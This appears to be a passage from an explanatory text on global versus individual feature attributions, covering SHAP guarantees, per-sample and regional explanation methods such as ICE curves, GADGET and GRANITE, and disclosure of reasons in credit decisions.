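Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep marginal replacement but change the points at which they compute SHAP values. Their extended support contains every combination of values that the features take separately, even if the combination itself never occurs. In the example, it is the whole grid. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the function doesn't depend on the feature there.

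One direction is immediate, because a feature that never changes the output never contributes anything. For the other direction, they write the SHAP value as a difference between two averages, $\phi_i = A_i f - B_i f$. Here $A_i f$ is a weighted average of the expected predictions from coalitions that include feature $i$, and $B_i f$ is the same average after removing feature $i$ from each coalition. The argument then runs as follows:

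1. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$ everywhere.
2. $B_i f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$, since none of its coalitions include that feature. So $A_i f$ doesn't depend on it either.
3. The operation $A_i$ turns functions that ignore feature $i$ into functions that ignore feature $i$. It also never gives two different functions the same result.
4. For a function on a finite grid, these two facts mean that only a function that ignores feature $i$ can have a result that ignores it. So $f$ ignores feature $i$.

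The second half of step 3 is the main part of the proof. One of the coalitions in $A_i$ contains all the features, and its expected prediction is the function itself. Some of the original function therefore remains in the result, and the proof shows that the other coalitions can't cancel it. The argument fails if the SHAP values are zero only at real samples, because step 1 then holds only at those samples, while the averages also use the function's values elsewhere.

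Scores in practice are rarely exactly zero, so a second theorem covers small ones. Suppose the predictions lie between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and the mean absolute SHAP of feature $i$ is at most $\epsilon$ when both the samples and the replacement values come from the extended distribution, in which the features are independent. Then some function $g$ that ignores feature $i$ satisfies

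$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] \leq d^2\epsilon,$$

where the average is also over the extended distribution.

This guarantee is weak for the mean absolute SHAP values that analysts usually see. With ten features and a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.001, the bound on the mean squared difference is 0.1, which allows a typical difference of about 0.3 between predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.0025 the bound is 0.25, which is uninformative because a function that always returns one half comes that close to any model. An intermediate step in the proof gives a more useful bound, $d^2$ times the mean squared SHAP value. If none of the feature's SHAP values exceeds 0.001 in magnitude, the typical difference with ten features is at most 0.01.

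The average over the extended distribution can also understate the error on real samples. Suppose a dataset has ten identical columns of coin flips. Only two of the 1,024 combinations in the extended support occur in the data, so the mean squared difference on real samples could be up to 512 times the average.

#### Shuffling every column

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove the same kind of bound directly for KernelSHAP's output, so it holds even if that output approximates the exact SHAP values poorly. The bound becomes $d^2(\epsilon + \eta)$, where $\eta$ measures how far the output is from what KernelSHAP would give with unlimited data.

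The fix needs no change to the software:

1. Shuffle every column of the dataset separately.
2. Run KernelSHAP on the shuffled dataset.
3. Average the absolute values for each feature.

Shuffling each column separately breaks the dependence between columns, so the shuffled rows are samples from the extended distribution. In the grid example, the corners now make up a quarter of the rows, and feature 1 has a SHAP value of 2 or −2 in each of them. Its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.5, so an analyst would no longer delete the feature.

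Feature 2 also scores 0.5 after the shuffle, although it isn't needed on the real data. A sufficiently small score justifies deleting a feature, but a large one doesn't show that the feature is needed, because the score may come entirely from impossible combinations of feature values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better methods than SHAP for deleting features, and they offer the shuffle to people who already use SHAP for this purpose.

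#### How often this happens

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the function on the ring with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under constraints, rather than by training a model. They required the SHAP value of feature 1 to be zero in every cell that contains data, and searched for the function whose output changed most between two cells that differ only in feature 1. A linear program works here because SHAP values are linear in the function's outputs. How often training produces a similar function is an open question.

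Exact cancellation at every sample seems unlikely to arise by accident. Partial cancellation is more plausible, since flexible models can produce extreme outputs away from their data. For example, the Boston regression predicted house values of −1,000, though there the impossible cases inflated the SHAP values instead of hiding an effect. Someone who wanted to hide a feature's influence could also build the cancellation deliberately, much as researchers have built discriminatory models that appear fair when explained with KernelSHAP.

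The harm so far may be limited. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent scientific papers that use mean absolute SHAP, on subjects from drinking water to dementia. Most focus on the highest-ranked features, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that scientists are careful about deleting the others. But in one of the papers, the researchers chose the top 4 of 32 features for closer study, so they would have missed a hidden feature even without deleting it.

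Averaging affects permutation importance differently. If a model is exactly right on the data, zero importance under squared loss means that no replacement changed any prediction, so the feature is unnecessary there. In the grid example, the scores are 3 for feature 1 and 4 for feature 2. If the model makes errors, replacing a feature's values can lower the error for some samples and raise it for others, and these changes can cancel in the average. The model that memorised random amounts by customer number relied heavily on that number, yet the number's importance on held-out data was zero.

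### What averages are good for

An average is the right quantity for decisions that apply to a whole population. Suppose the hospital that uses the risk score $10a + 100b$ has to choose which condition to test for when it will already know the other, and each point of error in a patient's score costs it $1. Without the test for $a$, the best predictions are wrong by 5 points on average. Without the test for $b$, the hospital would assume that nobody has the rare condition and be wrong by 100 points for 1% of patients, an average error of 1 point. A test that costs $3 per patient is therefore worth buying for $a$ but not for $b$.

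The patient with a SHAP value of 99 for $b$ doesn't change this answer. The hospital can't tell who has the rare condition until it has tested them, so it has to weight the large benefit to each such patient by the small chance of finding one, as an average does. The answer does depend on how the cost of an error grows with its size. If the cost grew with the square of the error, the test for $b$ would save 99 per patient and the test for $a$ only 25. A real decision usually comes with costs that determine which of the two losses to use, a choice that looked arbitrary in the rare-feature table.

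Goldwasser and Hooker give the example of a scientist who uses a model of disease risk to choose genes for further study. Her budget covers only a few genes, so she needs one ranking for the whole dataset rather than one for each patient.

Averages also save time, because a model may have thousands of features and nobody can study the distribution of scores for each one. The developers interviewed by Okeson and colleagues used averages to check that a model relied on sensible features, to decide which features to examine more closely, and to describe the model to coworkers.

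Averaging also has the less obvious advantage of removing luck from the scores. The applicant who repaid her loan scored 0.21 for income because replacing her income with another person's raised her predicted default probability from 0.2 to 0.5. If she had defaulted, with the same model and the same features, the replacement would have lowered her loss from 0.64 to 0.25, and her score would have been −0.39.

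If 0.2 is her true probability of default, the expected score is $0.8 \times 0.21 + 0.2 \times (-0.39) = 0.09$. The average over many applicants like her would be close to that and would correctly show that income improves the predictions. Her own score can't show this, because it depends on a single outcome. For the same reason, the negative scores in 18 Boston districts don't prove that the forest misused its top feature there. Some of those districts may have had unusual house prices.

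Epidemiologists use the term "individualistic fallacy" for the mistake of always preferring the individual level. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* criticises the belief that associations among individuals are inherently more truthful than associations among groups. The level of analysis should depend on the question, so a question about a policy for everyone should be studied at the group level.

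### From the group to the individual

The opposite mistake is the ecological fallacy, which draws conclusions about individuals from figures about their group. The classic discussion, Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), used the 1930 United States census. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53 (later corrected to −0.46). Among individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was slightly positive, at 0.12. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native population was more literate.

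The inference fails because group totals don't determine what happens inside the group. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* explains Robinson's argument with a two-by-two table. If a researcher knows only how many people were exposed and how many had a disease, many different tables fit those totals, including some in which the exposed people are the healthy ones.

Global attributions do not show which samples each feature affects. Suppose two features each matter to half of the samples. They could matter to the same half, with neither affecting the rest, or to opposite halves, as in the simulation by Casalicchio and colleagues. Both cases can produce the same pair of global scores.

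Several common readings of a ranking fail for this reason:

| Inference about one person | A case where it fails |
|---|---|
| The feature ranks low, so it had little effect on her prediction. | The rare condition ranks second by mean absolute SHAP but adds 99 points for a patient who has it. |
| The feature ranks first, so it was probably the main factor for her. | If 4% of patients had the rare condition, it would rank first with 7.68, but the common condition would have the larger SHAP value for the other 96%. |
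| The treatment raises predictions on average, so it would raise hers. | If $g = 1$ for three quarters of patients and the outcome is $x \cdot g$, treatment raises the average by 1 but lowers the outcome by 2 for the remaining quarter. |

In the second case, even guessing the most likely answer from the average goes wrong, because a few very large values can lift an average above nearly everyone in the group. So "higher on average" doesn't imply "higher for most people".

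Okeson and colleagues warn that an average can also conceal harmful behaviour towards a particular group, such as older patients. Permutation importance for the whole dataset is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size. If a feature scores 2 for 95% of patients and −10 for the other 5%, the overall score is 1.4. An analyst relying on that score would keep the feature, even though it makes predictions for the small group much worse.

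A global score supports a few conclusions about individuals. If a doctor knows only that a patient comes from the same population, the average is a reasonable estimate of that patient's score, although it may be far off. Mean absolute SHAP also limits how common large effects can be. Because absolute values are never negative, the share of samples with a SHAP value of size $t$ or more can't exceed the mean absolute SHAP divided by $t$. For the rare condition, the limit is $1.98/99 = 2\%$, and the true share is 1%. The doctor can conclude from the global score that effects of 99 points are rare, but she needs the patient's own SHAP value to find out whether this patient has one.

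## How to see single predictions behind a global ranking

A patient's SHAP values show whether a rare condition raised her risk score, but reading every person's values is impractical in a large dataset. An analyst can instead summarise the values in several ways, plot them all, or look for groups of people in which each feature has a similar effect on the predictions.

Okeson and colleagues compared several summaries on a model that predicts from 1994 US census records whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. By mean absolute SHAP, capital gain ranked third with a score of 0.73, well above the 0.43 for hours worked per week. But capital gain had one of the three largest SHAP values for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Large values for a minority of people can give a feature a high rank. If capital gain had a SHAP value of zero for everyone else, an average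 absolute value of 3.65 among that 20% would give 0.73 overall.

### Four summaries of the same values

| Summary | What it reveals | What it still hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | The average size of a feature's effect | Whether many people have small effects or a few have large ones |
| Range, from the lowest SHAP value to the highest | Features that matter a lot to at least one person | How many people have such values |
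| Typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th | Features that matter to a sizeable group | Effects on fewer than 5% of people |
| Top-three frequency, the share of people for whom the feature is among the three largest | Features that often lead individual explanations | How large the effects are |

In the census model, capital loss ranked eighth by the mean but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. In a model of mortality, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count ranked high by typical range. The red count's large range may therefore come from a few outliers.

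The typical range can miss the people a doctor worries about. For the condition in the previous section, which affects 1% of patients, the range is 100 points but the typical range is zero. Top-three frequency can also miss a feature's influence, since a feature that ranks fourth for everyone scores zero. None of the four summaries shows which people the feature matters for, or whether a high value raises or lowers the prediction.

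### What seven developers did with them

Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten developers, who all ranked features by the average size of their attributions. Seven of them returned in 2020 for a session of about an hour with either the census model or the mortality model. The first notebook showed them the usual ranking and plots of every SHAP value, and the second added the other three rankings. With each notebook, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone outside the field, and what they would do next to debug it.

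Three participants looked for features that ranked high in all four lists, and five looked into the disagreements between the lists. One of those five traced capital gain's high mean to outliers in the data. Another participant started from the top-three ranking for the mortality model and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values.

The participants also became less sure of their first reading, which had usually been based on three to five features. After seeing the extra rankings, one reported wider "confidence intervals" on each feature's importance, and another didn't know which ranking to trust. Okeson and colleagues count this as a success because they had hoped to reduce overconfidence, but they didn't measure whether the second set of answers was more accurate than the first.

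Participants complained most often about time. One said that people in industry are often too rushed to explore further rankings, though the worry might fade with practice.

The study had only seven experienced users and two datasets, too few to show how common any of these reactions is. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of the doubt may have come from looking at the model twice. The more useful finding may be that participants gave simple, confident answers even though the plots in the first notebook already contained the full distribution of SHAP values.

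### Plotting every value

For each feature, Lundberg and colleagues plot one dot per person along a line, positioned by the feature's SHAP value and coloured by the value of the feature itself. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. The plot shows the size, frequency and direction of the feature's effects. In their mortality data, the rare but large effects of some medical tests appear as long tails of dots.

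A second kind of plot has the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In an additive model, everyone with the same feature value has the same SHAP value, so vertical spread is a sign that features interact. In the mortality data, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. An analyst can see this by colouring the dots by age, but has to guess that age is the right feature to try. Interactions among three or more features are harder to spot.

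The same approach works for each sample's loss. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long procedures would take, then simulated three years of use. Partway through, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but a plot of one room's contribution to the loss over time showed when it began. Another plot revealed a real, temporary problem in the electronic records that had affected the feature for general anaesthesia.

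### One curve for each sample

A SHAP value describes a sample as it is. To see how its prediction would respond to other values of a feature, an analyst can draw an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced. The curve for sample $i$ and feature $j$ is

$$\text{ICE}_{ij}(v) = f(v, x_{i,-j}),$$

where $v$ runs over possible values of the feature and everything else about the sample stays fixed. The average of all the curves is the partial dependence plot.

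Suppose a model returns $3x_1$ when $x_3$ is positive and $-3x_1$ otherwise, and the two cases are equally common. The average curve for $x_1$ is flat, as if the feature had no effect, but half of the curves for individual samples rise steeply and half fall. If the model were additive, all the curves would be parallel. The curves don't show which other feature determines their direction, and with hundreds of samples they can be hard to tell apart.

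ICE curves also have the problem of impossible inputs. When Hooker and Mentch gave two features a correlation of 0.9, the ICE curves of their neural networks strayed far from the true relationship. In their plots, a solid line marks the part of each curve that is plausible given the sample's other features, and it is better to ignore the rest.

Casalicchio and colleagues draw a similar curve for importance. It shows how much a sample's loss changes when the feature takes each possible value. For the earlier dataset with $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$, outcomes of $2x$ and a model that computes $2x$, the changes in squared error are:

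| Sample | $x$ set to 1 | $x$ set to 2 | $x$ set to 3 | $x$ set to 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Average | 14 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 10 |

Each row is one sample's importance curve, and the row's average is the single-sample score from the previous section. The bottom row is the average curve, which shows which replacement values increase the error most. The average over all samples and replacement values is the permutation importance, 10. Computing these curves requires the true outcomes, and the curves don't show whether a replacement raised or lowered the prediction.

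### Splitting the data into regions

Instead of inspecting hundreds of curves, an analyst can have a program search for the feature that separates them. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, introduced a method called GADGET, which builds a decision tree for this purpose. In its simplest version it works as follows:

1. Draw an ICE curve for every sample and subtract the curve's own average, so that only its shape matters.
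2. At each point along the curves, add up the squared distances between the individual curves and the average curve. The total measures how differently the feature acts on different samples.
3. Try every available split of the data, such as $x_3 \leq 0$ against $x_3 > 0$, and recompute the total with a separate average curve on each side.
4. Keep the split with the lowest total, and repeat within each part until further splits bring little improvement.

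The model above is simple enough to split by hand. We can use four samples that cover every combination of $x_2 = \pm 1$ and $x_3 = \pm 1$, and evaluate the curves for $x_1$ at −1, 0 and 1. The two samples with $x_3 = 1$ have the curve $(-3, 0, 3)$ and the other two have $(3, 0, -3)$. The average curve is $(0, 0, 0)$, so the squared deviations from it sum to $9 + 0 + 9 = 18$ for each sample and 72 in total.

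Splitting on $x_2$ leaves one rising and one falling curve on each side. The average curves stay flat, and the total is still $36 + 36 = 72$. Splitting on $x_3$ puts identical curves together, so the total falls to zero. The method therefore splits on $x_3$ and produces two average curves, one rising and one falling. When Herbinger and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 samples from nearly the same function, GADGET made a single split, at $x_3 \approx 0$.

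They also applied GADGET to a model that predicts whether COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of violent reoffending as high or low, using the same 3,373 defendants as Fisher and colleagues. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. GADGET split the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by the number of prior offences. Splitting them into these four groups removed 86% of the variation in how the features affected the predicted risk.

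The differences by ethnicity and sex remained small for older defendants with few prior offences and for younger ones with many. They were larger for older defendants with many prior offences and for younger ones with few. An auditor who saw only the average curves would have missed this. The model imitates COMPAS, a commercial system, and may behave differently from it.

GADGET can split on the wrong feature when features are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the ICE version chose the wrong first split for a neural network in 9 of 30 runs. A version that moves each value only a short distance, as Zhu and Apley's importance measure does, never chose the wrong one. GADGET's SHAP version tends to overlook interactions among three or more features because SHAP divides each interaction among the features involved. In one test with boosted trees, it made the correct second split in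 about 90% of runs when it recalculated the SHAP values after the first split, but in only 10% when it didn't.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from curves to scores. The method searches for regions in which different importance measures agree. This can reduce disagreements caused by interactions and those between marginal and conditional replacement. For boosted trees trained on bike rentals, the gap between ordinary and conditional permutation importance fell to 26% of its original size after one level of splits, 6% after two and 3% after three. The gap between permutation importance and a feature's importance by itself fell to 42%, 16% and 6% at the same levels.

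The methods agree partly because the regions are small. In a region with a single sample, every replacement value would be the sample's own, so every method would give every feature a score of zero. GRANITE guards against this with a minimum region size, and three levels produce at most eight regions. GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as bike use does between working days and days off. Smooth changes may require too many regions to interpret.

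Regional scores are also narrower than global ones because they measure a feature's importance only within each region. After a split separates $x_3 = 1$ from $x_3 = -1$, $x_3$ is constant in each region and gets no importance there, even though it determines the direction of the effect of $x_1$. The analyst therefore has to report the splits with the scores.

Other recent methods build the regions into the model or use them as the explanation. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes models that use a separate curve for a feature in each region. The paper shows that the variation left within a region is the smallest error a single curve can make there. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) describes a search for a region whose inputs nearly always lead to outputs in a certain range, while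 inputs outside it rarely do.

### Grouping predictions made for different reasons

Clustering can find groups of predictions with similar attributions without defining the groups in advance. Lundberg and colleagues clustered people in the mortality data by their SHAP values instead of their features. Age and weight have different units, but their SHAP values are both in units of the prediction. Features that the model ignores also don't affect the grouping. They found many groups of people with similar risks for similar reasons.

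Clustering can also reveal that a model makes correct predictions for a bad reason. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered maps of the pixels an image classifier used. For one group of horse pictures, the classifier relied on a source tag printed on the photographs. Test accuracy did not reveal this because the test pictures had the same tag.

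Clusters can also suggest differences that don't exist in the model's behaviour. In the two-feature lending example, all applicants with a high income get the same prediction, whatever their number of accounts. Yet their SHAP values for income and accounts are −0.10 and −0.05 if they have few accounts, and −0.20 and 0.05 if they have many. A clustering program could put these applicants in separate groups, which would make it seem that the model approves them for different reasons.

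In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) avoid SHAP values partly for this reason. They cluster samples by how much each sample's loss rises without each feature, as in LOCO, and assign each sample its cluster's average scores. In their simplest test, the model returns $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is negative and $x_3 + x_4$ when it is positive. Their method identified 97% of the features the model used for each sample, compared with 41% for SHAP values.

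The figure for SHAP looks too low. All the features have a mean of zero, so when $x_6$ is negative, the exact SHAP values of the first four are $0.75x_1$, $0.75x_2$, $0.25x_3$ and $0.25x_4$. Ranking the features by the size of these values would identify about 80% of those in use. SHAP gives some credit to $x_3$ and $x_4$ when the model isn't using them, but the new method's true advantage is probably smaller than the one in the paper's table.

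On real data, Amoukou and Brunel replaced the highest-ranked features with zeros and measured how much worse the predictions became. Their method did best on a diabetes dataset, where clustered SHAP values were no better than individual ones. On California house prices, it did best only for the top three features. The method can also fail to separate groups in which a feature has opposite effects, because the squared losses can be identical in both, as they were for the treatment that helped some patients and harmed others. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed change in the prediction to the data used for clustering.

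### When a person is owed reasons

Summaries, regions and clusters help the people who build or audit a model, but an applicant turned down by a lender needs to know about her own case. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle her to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot just write that she failed to reach the required score.

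A global ranking can't supply these reasons. Suppose the lender in the two-feature example refuses everyone whose predicted default probability is above 0.15. Both kinds of low-income applicant are then refused, with these SHAP values:

| Refused applicant | Prediction | Income | Number of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, many accounts | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Low income, few accounts | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

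Both features have a high global score, but the second applicant's small number of accounts counted in her favour. A refusal letter that gave it as a reason would be wrong.

The reasons also depend on whom the lender compares her with. For credit scoring systems, the official commentary on Regulation B accepts comparing each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who only just passed. If a model adds up points, the comparison with all applicants gives each factor's SHAP value. With other models, the lender makes the same choice when it chooses whose data fills in missing features. If it uses only approved applicants, who all have high incomes here, the first applicant's SHAP values become 0.40 for income and 0.10 for accounts. Income then explains 80% of the difference instead of 57%.

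The commentary also says the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. This favours marginal replacement, because conditional replacement can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Even then, a SHAP value explains the past decision and doesn't guarantee that changing the feature would lead to approval.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this right from August 2026. SHAP values would provide only part of this explanation, since they don't show what a loan officer did with the model's output or which rule was used to refuse a loan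 based on the predicted probability.

### What to disclose with a score

A score of 0.20 for income means little until the reader knows what the lender compared and how. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use local attributions, and fill it in for a model of credit risk:

| What to disclose | Entry for the credit model |
|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | Boosted trees; one applicant's probability of default |
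| What counts as a feature, and any grouping or removal of signs | The 14 columns of the table |
| The reference data | 1,000 rows from the training data |
| How missing features are filled in | Marginal replacement |
| How coalitions are chosen | TreeSHAP, which covers all of them |
| Which axioms hold | Shapley's four, among others |
| Approximations, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact calculation, no sampling error |
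| A check that the scores depend on what the model learned | Passed: scores from a randomised model look different |
| A test of accuracy or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 under small random changes |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

(Infidelity measures how far the scores are from predicting the model's actual response to the changes.)

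The first five items define the score. Without them, two lenders could report different scores for the same applicant and model, and both could be right. The later items help a reader judge how far to trust the score. Sarpong and Commey propose the list, and no professional body has adopted it as a standard.

The example also shows why readers should check the entries in a completed checklist. TreeSHAP's calculation is exact for the 1,000 reference rows, but another 1,000 rows would give slightly different scores, so "no sampling error" is too strong. The correlation of 0.71 is a more useful entry because it shows the applicant that the scores for her income and debt-to-income ratio could change considerably under conditional replacement.

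The checklist is for local scores, so a global ranking built from them also needs entries for which summary produced it, which people it covers, and whether the order stayed the same after retraining. For the census model, a careful reader who saw "mean absolute SHAP over the training data" would know that capital gain's third place might come from a minority of people. Adding that capital gain ranks in the top three for 20% of people would confirm it.
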